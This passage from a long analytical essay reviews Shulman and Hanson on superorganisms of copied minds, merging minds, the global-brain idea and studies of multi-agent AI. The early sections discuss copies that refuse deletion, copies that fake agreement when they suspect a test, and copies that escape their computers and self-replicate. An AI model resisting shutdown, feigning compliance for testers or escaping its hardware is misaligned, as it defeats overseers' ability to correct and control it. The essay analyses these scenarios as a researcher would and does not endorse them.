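Loyalty would be most valuable where the law is weak. If a company improves an emulation and sells it, pirates have a huge incentive to copy it, and the extra workers drive down wages. A superorganism that owned the improvement could avoid this by limiting its own numbers.

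### One copy's decision

Suppose an emulated translator called Mara saves her state every morning. By evening the running copy is tired, and replacing her with a fresh copy from the morning file would earn her group an extra $100. She agrees to be ended if:

*w* × *b* > *c*

The group gains *b*, and *c* is what Mara thinks she would lose, expressed in money. The weight *w*, always 0.5 in this example, is how much she values a dollar for the group compared with a dollar for herself. The formula resembles Hamilton's rule, but *w* comes from her values instead of her genes.

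| Mara's view that evening | Group's gain (*b*) | Gain as she weighs it (*w* × *b*) | Her loss (*c*) | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being ended is death | $100 | $50 | $5 million | Refuses |
| She would only lose a day's memories | $100 | $50 | $20 | Accepts |
| She would only lose a day's memories, but she fell in love that day | $100 | $50 | $2,000 | Refuses |
| Being ended is death, but it would save the group from ruin | $20 million | $10 million | $5 million | Accepts |

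The third row is a problem for Shulman's argument. Mara sincerely agreed to be ended when she saved the file that morning, but she didn't know what would happen that day, and only the copy that has to keep the promise knows what it will lose by keeping it.

Shulman's tests would include staged situations. For example, testers could run the morning file through a thousand simulated days and tell each copy in the evening that it was about to be deleted. They would probably discover a general fear of deletion, but they couldn't stage every event, and a copy that suspected a test might pretend to agree. Shorter lives would help, because less can happen to Mara in an hour than in a day. Even so, if one copy in a million refuses, a group that deletes a billion copies a day will have a thousand refusals a day.

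How much damage those copies do depends on whether they can escape the computers they run on. Howe and colleagues point out that most cancers die with the body they grow in, but a few, in dogs, Tasmanian devils and clams, can spread to new hosts. Similarly, a copy that refuses to end may do little harm if it can't leave its computer. If it escapes and copies itself, its descendants will all refuse to end too.

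### Dictators and inspectors

Shulman's first conclusion was that superorganisms could make it easier for somebody to take over the world and impose bad values on it permanently. A government could fill its army, police and civil service with copies of one tested mind, and replace them regularly so that none lost faith in the cause. It might have enough copies to assign one to watch each of the other residents. A dictator with such forces would have much less reason than past dictators to fear that his soldiers would change sides. Shulman noted that the same police could enforce a liberal constitution, or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

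A superorganism might also be harder to deter from war. Shulman imagined a country that could destroy its enemy with a first strike but would lose 90 percent of its inhabitants in the retaliation. Ordinary people would each face a 90 percent chance of death. A superorganism might regard the same loss as routine, since it could replace its members from saved files. If its population doubled every month, it would recover in just over three months. To deter it, an enemy would have to threaten its saved files, its computers or whatever else it cared about.

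Shulman's second, more hopeful conclusion was that copied minds could help countries enforce treaties. Without central control, competition could push emulations to alter their minds in risky ways, until the survivors had lost much of what people value. Countries might want a treaty against this but not trust one another to keep it. Shulman proposed joint inspection teams with copies from each side. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, which would leave little room for hidden codes. Each would regularly be reset to an earlier saved state, so it couldn't take military secrets home. Enough agreements of this kind might create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single authority that can overcome any challenge within its territory, here the whole world.

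Since emulations might develop inhuman values before they reached any such agreement, Shulman recommended choosing and testing the first ones carefully for benevolence.

He and Bostrom later returned to some of these ideas in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023). They suggest that a digital inspector could examine a private computer, report whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memories of everything else. They also argue that if someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either regulate their production or change the rule of one person, one vote. They don't think consent is enough to protect such minds, because an unusually obedient person could agree to be copied and become "an enormous exploited underclass". Someone like the Mara who accepts deletion so that her group can earn an extra $100 might agree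 to this.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, distinguished the general claim that evolution leads to superorganisms from a narrower one about emulations. Against the general claim, he argued that organisms share values mainly on small scales. The parts of one brain agree more than the members of a family, and a firm's staff agree more than a nation's citizens. When parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. Hanson thought Shulman was treating values as a small file that every part of a mind could share, when they might be hard to separate from everything else the mind has learned.

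This is a good reason to doubt that one superorganism would take over the world just by growing. The historical evidence is weaker, because nobody has ever staffed a nation with copies of one person. But even copies would have to do different jobs in different places.

Hanson's next objection was that frequent resets would slow innovation. If one copy becomes an excellent surgeon and another an excellent engineer, there may be no easy way to combine what they've learned. A group that makes all its workers from one file would have to use a mind that is fairly good at everything but worse at each job than a specialist. Shulman's method allows saving a copy after it has learned something, so the group could keep a separate file for each profession. But after ten years of separate work, the surgeon and the engineer might disagree as much as two siblings who grew up together. Shulman's frequent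 resets would keep their values from changing and would also prevent most learning.

Hanson also doubted that testing and training could make minds much more loyal without making them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly, since evolution and culture have long adapted people to close-knit teams. This argument is less persuasive because human evolution favoured loyalty to small groups of people with different genes, and it might have left a lot of room for greater loyalty between copies.

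Hanson then argued that emulations could get most of the same benefits from property, contracts and trade. Before a copy started running, it could agree to end when it could no longer pay for its computer. This would require far less devotion than being a member of a superorganism. Society would need property rights anyway to protect emulations from strangers, so applying them among copies would take little extra effort.

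Here Hanson undermines the inference that superorganisms will win because ending copies is profitable. An employer wants copies to stop on time and doesn't care whether love or a contract makes them do it. But if Mara changes her mind, somebody has to enforce the contract, and Shulman expected loyalty to matter most where enforcement fails, as in piracy or between nations.

Hanson leaves Shulman's fear of dictatorship mostly intact, because a government needs a great many reliable police officers, not a superorganism that fills the world or develops new skills in every profession. Hanson also accepts that workers in the same job would often be copies of one well-trained emulation, and that these copies would agree with each other somewhat more easily.

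The exchange was about emulations, but Shulman had already extended the argument to other copyable software in a January 2010 talk in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. In *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, an online discussion of Hanson's reply, Shulman said that emulation probably wouldn't come first and that parts of the argument also applied without it. Most instances of today's AI models end when their task does, which is one of the arrangements he described.

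### The cost of being alike

An enemy could also exploit the blind spots that copies share. If a lie persuades one soldier to open the gates, it will probably persuade every other soldier copied from the same file. An enemy who stole that file could test a million lies on copies in private, then use one that worked.

Some insects seem to limit this kind of risk. A honey bee queen mates with about 12 males on average, according to *Characterization of the Active Microbiotas Associated with Honey Bees*, and the resulting mixed colonies resist disease better and produce more. They also have more grounds for conflict. Honey bee workers can lay their own eggs, but other workers quickly remove them. Species like this evolved from ancestors whose queens mated only once, so cooperation among close relatives came first and diversity later.

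A superorganism of copies might likewise start with one mind and add others once it could reliably police them. This would make it harder to fool, but it would have to rely more on rules and less on shared values, bringing it closer to the society Hanson described.

### Minds that merge

Copies could also merge. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) considered what would happen if two brains were joined closely enough for each to use the other's memories directly. An economist joined to a physicist might notice a connection between their subjects that neither would have known to ask about. This would also answer Hanson's objection about specialists, because the surgeon and the engineer could combine their knowledge without giving up their separate training.

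The two halves of the human brain communicate through a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. When surgeons cut the bundle, each half seems to have its own knowledge, preferences and attention. Sotala and Valpola therefore suggest that connecting two people's brains might produce a single mind. They estimate that this would take at least millions of connections. The implants they describe had far fewer. One that let a person control a robotic hand had 96 electrodes, and devices that restore hearing usually had 16 to 22.

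They thought an artificial extension of the brain, which they call an exocortex, would work better than a direct link. A person would grow used to the device over months or years, and could then connect it to someone else's. The plan rests on three assumptions:

- Most of the cortex processes information in basically the same way, so engineers would need to copy only one general method.
- Attention arises when different areas of the cortex compete and reinforce one another's signals, and an artificial area could join in.
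- The brain can move memories from one area to another, so it could also move them into the device.

Some evidence supports the first assumption. When researchers connected young animals' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part learned to process sight. But Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that they skip most of the engineering, and that nobody knows how to make sure a merged mind would be sane.

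If both people were already emulations, a programmer could connect a neuron in one to a neuron in the other as easily as connecting two neurons in the same brain. The receiving mind would still need to be able to interpret the signals. This would be easier for copies, because just after copying, corresponding neurons would do the same jobs in both. The longer the copies lived apart, the less well their neurons would match. Developers who average the weights of two AI models run into much the same limit.

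Many people wouldn't want to merge, because merging would expose their secrets and those of everyone who had confided in them. They would also risk merging with a flawed mind that an enemy had designed to damage the group. Two minds might discover a conflict only after merging, like the two communists Sotala and Valpola imagine, who find that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. Still, minds that didn't care about keeping a separate identity might outcompete those that did, much as Shulman expected of minds that accept deletion. Merging could also replace a treaty. If one mind wants to help Finland and another wants to help Sweden, a merged mind could pursue both aims, and neither side could later betray the other.

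Bostrom suggests that a single great intellect might be more efficient than many copies. It would also avoid the problem of making copies agree, but its parts could still drift apart, as Hanson's objection to large systems implies. Distance would make this worse for a fast mind. Light takes about 13 milliseconds to travel 4,000 kilometres, which a person would hardly notice. To a mind thinking a million times faster, a message from the other side of the continent would seem to take almost four hours, long enough for the two ends to do a lot of separate thinking.

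## Could a network of people and computers become one mind?

A global brain would need only people who read, write and click, while Sotala and Valpola's plan for merging minds needs a direct link between brains. Vinge imagined that such a network might wake up, but the researchers who took up the idea in the 1990s, many of them linked to a group in Brussels, mostly expected society to grow a nervous system gradually.

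### Society as a body, a library or a mind

In *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011), Francis Heylighen divided the history of the idea into three strands, which he called organicism, encyclopedism and emergentism. Heylighen is a systems theorist at the Free University of Brussels who has promoted the global brain since the 1990s, so his history leads up to his own theory.

Organicists compare society to a living body. The comparison goes back at least to Aristotle, and the British philosopher Herbert Spencer worked it out in detail in the late 19th century. Spencer wrote that a society, like an animal, grows, becomes more complex and comes to depend more on each of its parts. But he thought the comparison failed for consciousness, which is concentrated in a small part of an animal's body. In a society, every member can feel, and no separate organ feels for the rest. Heylighen objects that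 organicists ignore conflict and so tend to defend the existing order. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa, for example, told rebellious commoners that if the hands rose against the other organs, the whole body would die.

Encyclopedists wanted to collect all human knowledge and make it available to everyone. In 1935 the Belgian Paul Otlet described machinery that would record everything as it happened and let anyone read a chosen passage on a screen from an armchair. Three years later the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopedia that a large staff would keep up to date. He expected the shared understanding it created to bring world peace. Wikipedia hasn't brought peace, but it comes close to the encyclopedia Wells wanted, and by 2010 it had more than three million articles in English.

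Emergentists expect a higher level of consciousness to emerge. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, believed that living things become more conscious as they become more complex. He thought human communication was wrapping the planet in "a single thinking envelope", the noosphere. The Vatican suppressed his views, and his major works came out only after he died in 1955. In the early 1980s the physicist Peter Russell named the idea the "global brain". He and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress argued that a new level of organisation might appear once there were about as many people as neurons in a brain, which they put at ten billion. Heylighen calls this a coarse analogy. The brain has closer to 100 billion neurons, and the argument doesn't explain why a large number of connected people should become a mind.

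Heylighen preferred the work of Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American computer scientist. In 1977 Turchin described the *metasystem transition*, in which separate units come under a new level of control, as single cells did when they first formed animals. A nervous system goes through similar steps. In the simplest kind, each sensor connects directly to one muscle. Connections between these pathways come later, followed by learning, which changes the connections, and then thinking, which combines previously unconnected ideas. Turchin predicted that people would eventually join their nervous systems directly and form a "super-being".

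Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn launched the Principia Cybernetica Project in 1989 to develop this philosophy over the internet, and Heylighen joined a year later. Heylighen now says the project has been essentially dormant since Turchin's death. Research on the global brain continued at a Global Brain Institute, founded in 2012 with Heylighen as its director, according to PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* (2019).

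### Links that strengthen with use

Most of this history consists of comparisons with a brain, but Heylighen and Bollen (1996), in *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, tried to turn the comparison into something programmers could build. They thought the web already worked like a memory, since its links connect related documents much as one idea reminds a person of another. But the web couldn't learn, because a link existed only if an author had thought of it, and no author could know more than a tiny part of the web.

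Their solution imitates Hebb's rule, a theory of how brains learn. If two neurons are active in quick succession, the connection between them gets stronger. On the web, two pages would count as active when the same person visited one after the other. Bollen and Heylighen (1996), in *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, gave every possible link a strength and set three rules for changing it:

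- *Frequency.* When someone goes from A to B, the link from A to B gains 1.
- *Transitivity.* When someone goes from A to B and then to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5.
- *Symmetry.* When someone goes from A to B, the link from B back to A gains 0.3.

Suppose a site has pages about bread, yeast and beer. The author has linked bread to yeast and yeast to beer, and all link strengths start at zero. One after another, ten visitors read the pages on bread, then yeast, then beer.

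| Link | Strength after one visitor | After ten visitors | Rule responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread to yeast | 1 | 10 | Frequency |
| Yeast to beer | 1 | 10 | Frequency |
| Bread to beer | 0.5 | 5 | Transitivity |
| Yeast to bread | 0.3 | 3 | Symmetry |
| Beer to yeast | 0.3 | 3 | Symmetry |
| Beer to bread | 0 | 0 | None |

If the site displays a new link once its strength reaches 5, the tenth visit adds a link to beer that the bread page's author never planned. The new link overtakes the one to yeast if the next ten visitors click it, raising its strength to 15, but falls behind more popular links if they ignore it. Transitivity and symmetry therefore introduce new links and frequency selects the useful ones, a process Bollen and Heylighen compared to variation and selection in evolution.

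They tested the rules on a network of the 150 most common English nouns. Each page showed one noun and the ten words with the strongest links from it. At first, these words were random. Volunteers from the internet clicked the word they associated most closely with the noun, which took them to that word's page, and continued until they got bored, usually after about ten clicks. More than 600 people took part in each of two experiments, three months apart. Only the second used the symmetry rule.

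The network became organised quickly. At the start, the words most strongly linked to "mind" were "table", "order" and "figure". After 600 clicks, an average of four per noun, they were "thought", "idea" and "research". By the end of the second experiment, the words had fallen into nine groups that made sense to a reader. One contained "century", "day", "evening" and "week", though the rules contained no information about time. The groups from the two experiments overlapped by 76 percent, despite different volunteers and different random starting links. At least six of the 20 strongest links had first gained strength from transitivity or symmetry, before people began clicking on them.

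The rules also favored words that were already popular. Those words attracted more visitors, whose clicks made them more popular still, so in the first experiment almost every path ended in the same cluster. Words outside the cluster had few visitors and kept poor links. Symmetry reduced this problem by creating ways out of the cluster.

*Dynamic and adaptive structuring of the World Wide Web*, by Bollen and Heylighen, describes a later test in which a program with a fixed set of associations replaced the volunteers. The program trained 20 networks separately, with 3,000 clicks each. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the networks correlated at 0.79 with one another and at 0.82 with the program's own associations.

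The experiments show that clicks can transfer people's associations to a network fairly accurately, but not that the network became cleverer than those people. Any English speaker could have written a good list of words related to "mind". The method would be more valuable with millions of documents, more than anyone could read. But single words are much simpler than documents, and neither experiment tested whether people could find information faster in the reorganised network.

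### From memory to thinking

Heylighen and Bollen wanted the web first to learn and then to solve problems, using a method called spreading activation. Pages that match a question start with some activation and pass a share of it along their links, with stronger links carrying more. Each page adds up the activation it receives through different links, and the pages with the highest totals become the answers.

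Heylighen and Bollen's example is a dog that keeps licking a mirror. A search for those words might find nothing. But activation could spread from "dog" to "animal", from "mirror" to "glass" and from "licking" to "touching", and reach a document about animals that like to touch glass. A still more advanced web would discover rules that nobody had written down, for instance that most mirror-licking dogs have a particular nervous disease. It would also check its contents for gaps and contradictions, and send questions to the people most likely to resolve them. The users' brains would then be part of the web, and Heylighen and Bollen imagined thoughts passing from one person to the web, to another person and back again.

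They wrote in 1996 that the next few years would show whether this approach could overcome the technical problems. The web never adopted their rules, which would have required changing how servers exchange information. Search engines and online shops instead learned from people's clicks, using databases owned by individual companies. In Principia Cybernetica's *The Global Brain FAQ* (2000), Heylighen expected a central database to be only a short-term solution, because it fitted poorly with the idea of a brain that nobody controls.

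Heylighen and Bollen predicted that software would answer practically any question already answered somewhere on the web. Language models now come close to this, and they learned largely from text that millions of people had put online. Heylighen and Bollen were therefore right that the web could supply the common sense that earlier AI lacked. But the learning changes connections inside the models, while the links between web pages remain much as they were.

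### A gradual awakening

In Heylighen's account, society already has most of the parts of a nervous system. A table in Heylighen (1997) lists reporters and researchers as sense organs, libraries as memory, and governments, markets and voters as decision-makers. Computer networks speed up communication between these parts. Principia Cybernetica's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain* notes that people are still far more independent than the cells of an animal, and compares them instead to the cells of a slime mould or a sponge, which can live alone or together.

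The main obstacle is the free rider, who enjoys the benefits of cooperation without contributing. Heylighen and the social scientist Donald Campbell suggested in 1995 that shared culture can control free riders, because people who communicate closely tend to adopt the majority's rules. Groups with more cooperative rules should then do better, and better communication should spread those rules. Heylighen and Bollen added that people lose little by sharing knowledge, since they still have a fact after telling it to someone. They acknowledged that this doesn't apply to material goods, and that inventors often have good reason to keep their discoveries secret.

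This process differs from Vinge's awakening in who would be in charge. Vinge's network would become an entity in its own right. The FAQ states that the global brain could never suddenly stop obeying people, because its goals come from what they all do and want. It compares the global brain to a market, which generally supplies what buyers want. But markets can crash without anyone wanting them to, and the FAQ concedes that the system's side effects would sometimes need regulation.

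The difference in speed is less clear. Steady cooling can freeze water abruptly, and steadily growing connections might also cause a sudden change. Heylighen and Wilson (2021), in *Glimpsing the Global Brain*, discussed a possible "phase transition" of this kind, in which people become the neurons of a planetary brain. In a 2014 chapter, Heylighen expected the system to gain a practical form of omniscience and omnipotence, perhaps within a few decades. That change would be as dramatic as anything in Vinge's essay, though much slower than a takeoff of days or months.

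### Can a group be an intellect?

Bostrom's 1998 definition of superintelligence excluded companies and the scientific community. In 2003 he explained that such groups aren't integrated enough to count as intellects. By contrast, the economist Glen Weyl says in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) that "superintelligence is already all around us", in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures.

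Both are partly right, because they use the word differently. An aircraft company can design an airliner, which no employee could do alone. But if the company had to comfort a frightened child, one employee would have to do it, and the other ten thousand wouldn't make that person any better at it. Such a group can be far better than any individual at some tasks and no better at others, so it doesn't meet Bostrom's definition.

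Bostrom's 2014 book gave more attention to groups. *Superintelligence 5*, from the same online reading group as the notes on takeoff, summarises his idea of *collective superintelligence*, a system of many smaller intellects that is best at work they can divide up and do at the same time. Adding members or organising them better can improve it. According to AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?*, Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than any current human group.

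Today's companies therefore fail both definitions. Bostrom excluded them in 1998 because they weren't intellects, and in 2014 because they weren't powerful enough. The change helps Heylighen, because a very capable global brain could now count as superintelligent without becoming a single mind. Bostrom also thought that one form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. For example, a well-organised network of people might invent an AI system with a better mind than any of them.

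Existing groups are slow, however. The reading group's notes give the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react at once, but no faster than any other person. The company's larger intelligence went into hiring that employee and writing the rules, perhaps over months or years.

Adding people may not help much either. One participant in the discussion estimated, from unpublished data, that major scientific advances per scientist had fallen by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists had grown by about as much. The participant blamed poor organisation, since scientists can read only a small part of what their colleagues write. A physicist replied, much as Thorstad argues, that scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A web that brought the right papers to the right people could speed up science enormously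 if organisation is the main problem, but it would help much less if the physicist is right.

### Would it be a totalitarian collective?

Some people find the idea sinister. According to Principia Cybernetica, when Turchin and Joslyn announced their project in 1989, the computer scientist Joseph Goguen took words such as "control", "hierarchy" and "integration" as signs of a dangerous totalitarian ideology. Turchin and Joslyn replied that the words had technical meanings and that human freedom was essential to their philosophy.

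Principia Cybernetica's *The superorganism* gives Heylighen's fuller reply. He argued that the Soviet Union was a poor example of a social organism because it lacked feedback. Planners in Moscow couldn't work out how many left shoes people needed, and paid little attention to the effects of their orders. He also used a principle of the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, which implies that a system needs a variety of responses to deal with a varied world. If ants only ever followed existing trails, the colony would starve once the food they led to ran out. A global brain should therefore work best when its members think for themselves.

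This is a good argument that a uniform society would be stupid, but a dictator may prefer a stupid society that obeys. Heylighen also relied on a general trend towards freedom and democracy, which can reverse. Russia, for example, is much less free now than when he wrote in 2000.

There is also a tension in his theory, because it needs people to think differently but relies on pressure to conform to control free riders. He could answer that people need to agree only on basic rules. The FAQ makes this point with the example of traffic, where people can all go where they like because everyone drives on the same side of the road. But a majority can also use pressure to conform to impose its religion or its taste in books.

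The FAQ's answer on privacy has held up badly. It pointed out that a learning web needs only a count of how many people go from one page to another, not their identities, and that each user's personal profile could stay on their own computer. That design would have been possible, but many companies instead collected detailed records of what individuals do online, as some were already doing in 2000.

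### Could a network feel anything?

Heylighen thinks the global brain will have feelings in a limited sense. The FAQ defines a feeling as a system's reaction to something that helps or hinders its goals, and cites the grief that spread around the world after Princess Diana died in 1997. But millions of people can grieve at once without a larger mind grieving too. Spencer's view, that consciousness in a society remains spread among its members, fits the example just as well.

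The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2015) makes a better argument in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, and it doesn't involve the internet. He starts from materialism, the view that minds are entirely physical. Materialists generally accept that rabbits are conscious. They should also accept that aliens could be conscious if they behaved much as we do, even if their bodies were very strange. Suppose an alien's thinking parts were spread over a thousand small bodies that signalled to one another with light. Denying that the alien was conscious merely because there were gaps between its bodies would be prejudice.

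The United States also has separate parts that exchange huge amounts of information. It pursues goals, responds to its surroundings and monitors itself. *New Paper in Draft* (Schwitzgebel, 2012) counts the country's reports on itself and criticisms of itself as evidence. If those abilities are enough for the alien, a materialist needs a reason why they aren't enough for the United States. Schwitzgebel left open whether we should accept the conclusion, give up materialism, look for such a reason or distrust this style of philosophy.

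In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015), François Kammerer proposed a principle to rule out consciousness in groups like the United States. Schwitzgebel replied in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle might not rule out every existing group, and seemed invented for the purpose. He also objected that it would make a group's consciousness depend on details inside its members, so that two nations could do and say exactly the same things while only one was conscious.

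The argument is strongest as a challenge to materialists. A doubter can still question whether the United States behaves like the alien, since individual officials write its reports and diplomats speak for it. If Schwitzgebel is right, though, consciousness wouldn't be evidence of a new global brain, because a large country with newspapers and a postal service might already have been conscious in 1900. A lack of consciousness wouldn't rule out a global brain either, because Bostrom's definition doesn't require a superintelligence to be conscious.

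### What would count as evidence?

Supporters of the global brain have made some testable forecasts. The FAQ described a split of the network into rival systems as very unlikely, because a bloc that cut itself off would fall behind and have to open up. China has since blocked many of the most popular foreign websites, and most people there use Chinese services, yet the country has remained among the leaders in AI. The network hasn't split completely, but China has stayed partly separate for much longer than the FAQ's reasoning suggests.

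The FAQ also predicted that the internet would make economies more stable by matching buyers and sellers more efficiently. The worst financial crisis since the 1930s came eight years later. But by then, Heylighen (2007) had written in *The Global Superorganism* that smoother, faster exchanges make some processes unstable, and that society therefore needs a stronger nervous system. Both statements can be true if the instability comes first and better control comes later. However, unless someone specifies how much later, the theory is compatible with both stable and unstable economies.

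The central claim is even harder to test, because the FAQ defines a global brain so loosely that no observation could show that it doesn't exist. The FAQ says that a global brain could in principle exist without computers, since people have always passed ideas around, and that nobody can clearly imagine what it will eventually look like.

Heylighen and Bollen's most advanced web would detect contradictions and send them to the right people to resolve, which suggests a stricter test. With the owners' permission, researchers could put two conflicting statements in little-used databases about, say, beetles. If the right beetle expert soon received a question about them, and the same thing happened in many other fields without anyone arranging it, the network would be doing something no library does. At present, such errors mostly remain until someone happens to notice them.

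Researchers would also have to distinguish the network's intelligence from that of the AI systems in it. If the network's best answers came from a language model, and the model did just as well after researchers cut it off from the internet and other people, the intelligence would be in the model. The result would then be closer to Good's machine than to a global brain. There would be evidence for a global brain if the network regularly solved problems that neither its best AI system nor its best human experts could solve alone.

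## Do groups of AI agents behave like a collective mind?

Researchers can look for a collective mind more easily in a group of AI agents than in human society, because they can run the same agents together and apart. But a group may do well only because it contains one excellent member, or because it uses far more computing power than one agent would. To show that working together helps, researchers have to show that the group beats both its best member and a single agent that gets the same resources as the whole group.

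### How do you measure a group's intelligence?

The method comes from research on people. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues tested 699 people in 192 groups of two to five. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made moral judgments and negotiated over limited resources. Groups that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and a single statistical factor explained over 40 percent of the variation in their scores. In the first of the two studies, this factor predicted how well a group played checkers against a computer, but its smartest member's intelligence did not. Groups scored higher when their members took more equal turns speaking and were better at reading other people's emotions.

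Woolley and colleagues showed that a group can have a general level of ability, much as a person can. They did not ask whether the group did better than its best member, and a group could score consistently across different tasks while doing worse than that member would have done alone. Later researchers added this stricter comparison.

The comparison of resources matters because an AI model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose an agent answers 60 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If it makes five attempts at each question with independent mistakes, the majority answer will be right 68 percent of the time. The attempts don't draw on one another, so this improvement doesn't require a collective mind.

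Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reviewed nine studies of AI teams. In 123 comparisons, a team beat one agent's single attempt, but in 53 of them the advantage disappeared once the agent could make several attempts. In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single agent scored 67.0 percent on average and five agents that debated scored 71.5 percent. A majority vote among the same five agents before the debate scored 74.7 percent, so the team's advantage may not have come from discussion.

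Debate can make a group worse because agents sometimes talk one another out of correct answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of this. Suppose each round of discussion corrects 30 percent of the agents that are wrong and misleads 10 percent of those that are right. If 60 percent are right at the start, 66 percent are right after one round. If 90 percent are right at the start, the share falls to 84 percent. Further rounds bring both groups closer to 75 percent, so discussion helps a group that starts below that level and harms one that starts above it.

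Talking also can't give agents new information about a problem if they all started with the same information, though it may help them think about what they have. When agents know different things, talking can be essential. Suppose three agents each see one coin and have to say whether the number of heads is odd. The answer depends on all three coins, and seeing only one or two gives no clue to it. But real agents don't always manage to combine what they know. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave debating agents different clues to a problem, they did worse than random guessing among the four possible answers.

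How much a team of AI agents helps depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with matched computing budgets. On financial analysis, which agents could divide into parts, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team scored 39 to 70 percent lower than a single agent. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance on tasks where one agent already succeeded more than 45 percent of the time.

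In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared one agent with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts in a chain, giving each the same number of tokens for thinking. The single agent came first or statistically tied for first, except with the smallest budget, which was too small for useful reasoning. A single agent keeps all its earlier reasoning, while agents in a team pass on messages that may leave out something important. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become more competitive when there is too much material for one agent to use well.

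### Will the next intelligence explosion be a society?

These experiments mostly used small teams on short tasks. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect billions of people to work with hundreds of billions of AI agents. They expect intelligence to grow "like a city", a comparison Hanson also used against Yudkowsky, and call the usual picture of a single mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong".

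Evans and colleagues argue partly from history. Language let each generation build on what earlier ones had learned, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without knowing how they helped to run the economy. In their account, these changes were earlier intelligence explosions, and each created a new kind of group rather than a better individual brain. They see language models as continuing the series because the models learn from the written record of human social life. Agents can now also copy themselves, give the copies different parts of a problem and combine the results.

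Developers now train each model to behave well by correcting it, much as a parent corrects a child. Evans and colleagues doubt that this can work for billions of agents. They would rely more on institutions whose roles stay the same whoever fills them, like those of judge, lawyer and juror in a court. For example, a labour department's AI system could check a company's hiring system for discrimination, while other AI systems check the department's.

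The history is a weaker guide than they suggest. Human groups had to find ways to share work partly because nobody could enlarge a person's brain, but developers can enlarge an AI model. One of their own examples is evidence that intelligence in primates rose with the size of their social groups, but in that case the individual animals became cleverer.

An intelligence explosion among many AI agents could also be as sudden as the one Good described. If a company ran a million copies of an AI researcher and they built a better model within weeks, the process would be social in the sense Evans and colleagues mean. It would still be a feedback loop, and one company would own all the participants. Evans and colleagues are right that such a system would need rules and checks, but wrong to imply that these can replace policies for a fast takeoff by one project.

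### Is there a society inside a single model?

Their main experimental evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans and Agüera y Arcas helped to write. Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to four ordinary models and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Another AI model then searched what the models wrote for signs of conversation, such as a question followed by its answer, or an objection to an earlier step.

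The reasoning models produced this kind of text far more often. For example, DeepSeek-R1 generated questions and then answered them on many more problems than DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built from the same starting point. The difference was about 35 percentage points after adjusting for the length of the text.

Kim and colleagues tested whether this style improves reasoning by changing the internal activity of a smaller model with eight billion weights. They found a pattern that is active when people in a conversation express surprise, with words such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model solved number puzzles. One such puzzle is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, and a solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Accuracy on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, but fell to 23.8 percent when they pushed the pattern in the opposite direction.

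They also trained a model with three billion weights on these puzzles, rewarding it only for correct answers in the right format. Its output increasingly included questions about its own earlier statements and contradictions of them, although they didn't reward this. A version first trained on written dialogues reached about 38 percent accuracy early in training on the puzzles, compared with 28 percent for one first trained on monologues. The model trained on neither beforehand eventually caught up with the dialogue version.

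This is good evidence that a conversational style can help a model reason, but not that the model contains a society. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results much more often, as a careful person working alone would. The AI judge that identified the different "voices" assigned words to the right speaker only 69 percent of the time in transcripts of real debates between four people. The experiments that altered or trained models used small models, mostly on arithmetic puzzles, so they may not explain why the largest models reason well.

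Kim and colleagues leave open whether the text comes from a simulated group or one mind imagining a group. Evans and colleagues are less cautious and treat Kim's study as showing that robust reasoning is a social process. But if one model can produce all the useful disagreement by itself, the case for needing many agents is weaker. It would also help explain why Tran and Kiela's single agents did so well.

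### What happened when agents got their own social network?

Moltbook, a social network on which only AI agents can post, opened in January 2026. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) studied its first twelve days. The site had about 2.6 million registered agents, but only 38,830 of them wrote posts and 18,285 wrote comments. Two accounts wrote about 18 percent of the 1.8 million comments.

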